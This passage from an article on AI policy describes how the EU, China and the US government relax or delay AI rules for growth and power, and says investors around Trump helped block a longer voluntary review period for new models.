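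Governments can speed up AI, or relax their rules on it, for the sake of growth and power without any accelerationist creed. Europe and China are examples, as neither has an equivalent of Trump's circle of investors. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, and European leaders were worried about falling behind American companies. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. It also has some of the tightest AI controls of any country, including rules on deepfakes and on children's use. The American government is unusual in resisting binding rules even after the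 leading companies have asked for them.

The investors around Trump have influenced that resistance most. Without Sacks's phone call, Trump would probably have signed an order in May giving officials 90 days with each new model instead of 30. The longer review would still have been voluntary, and the draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing before Sacks objected.
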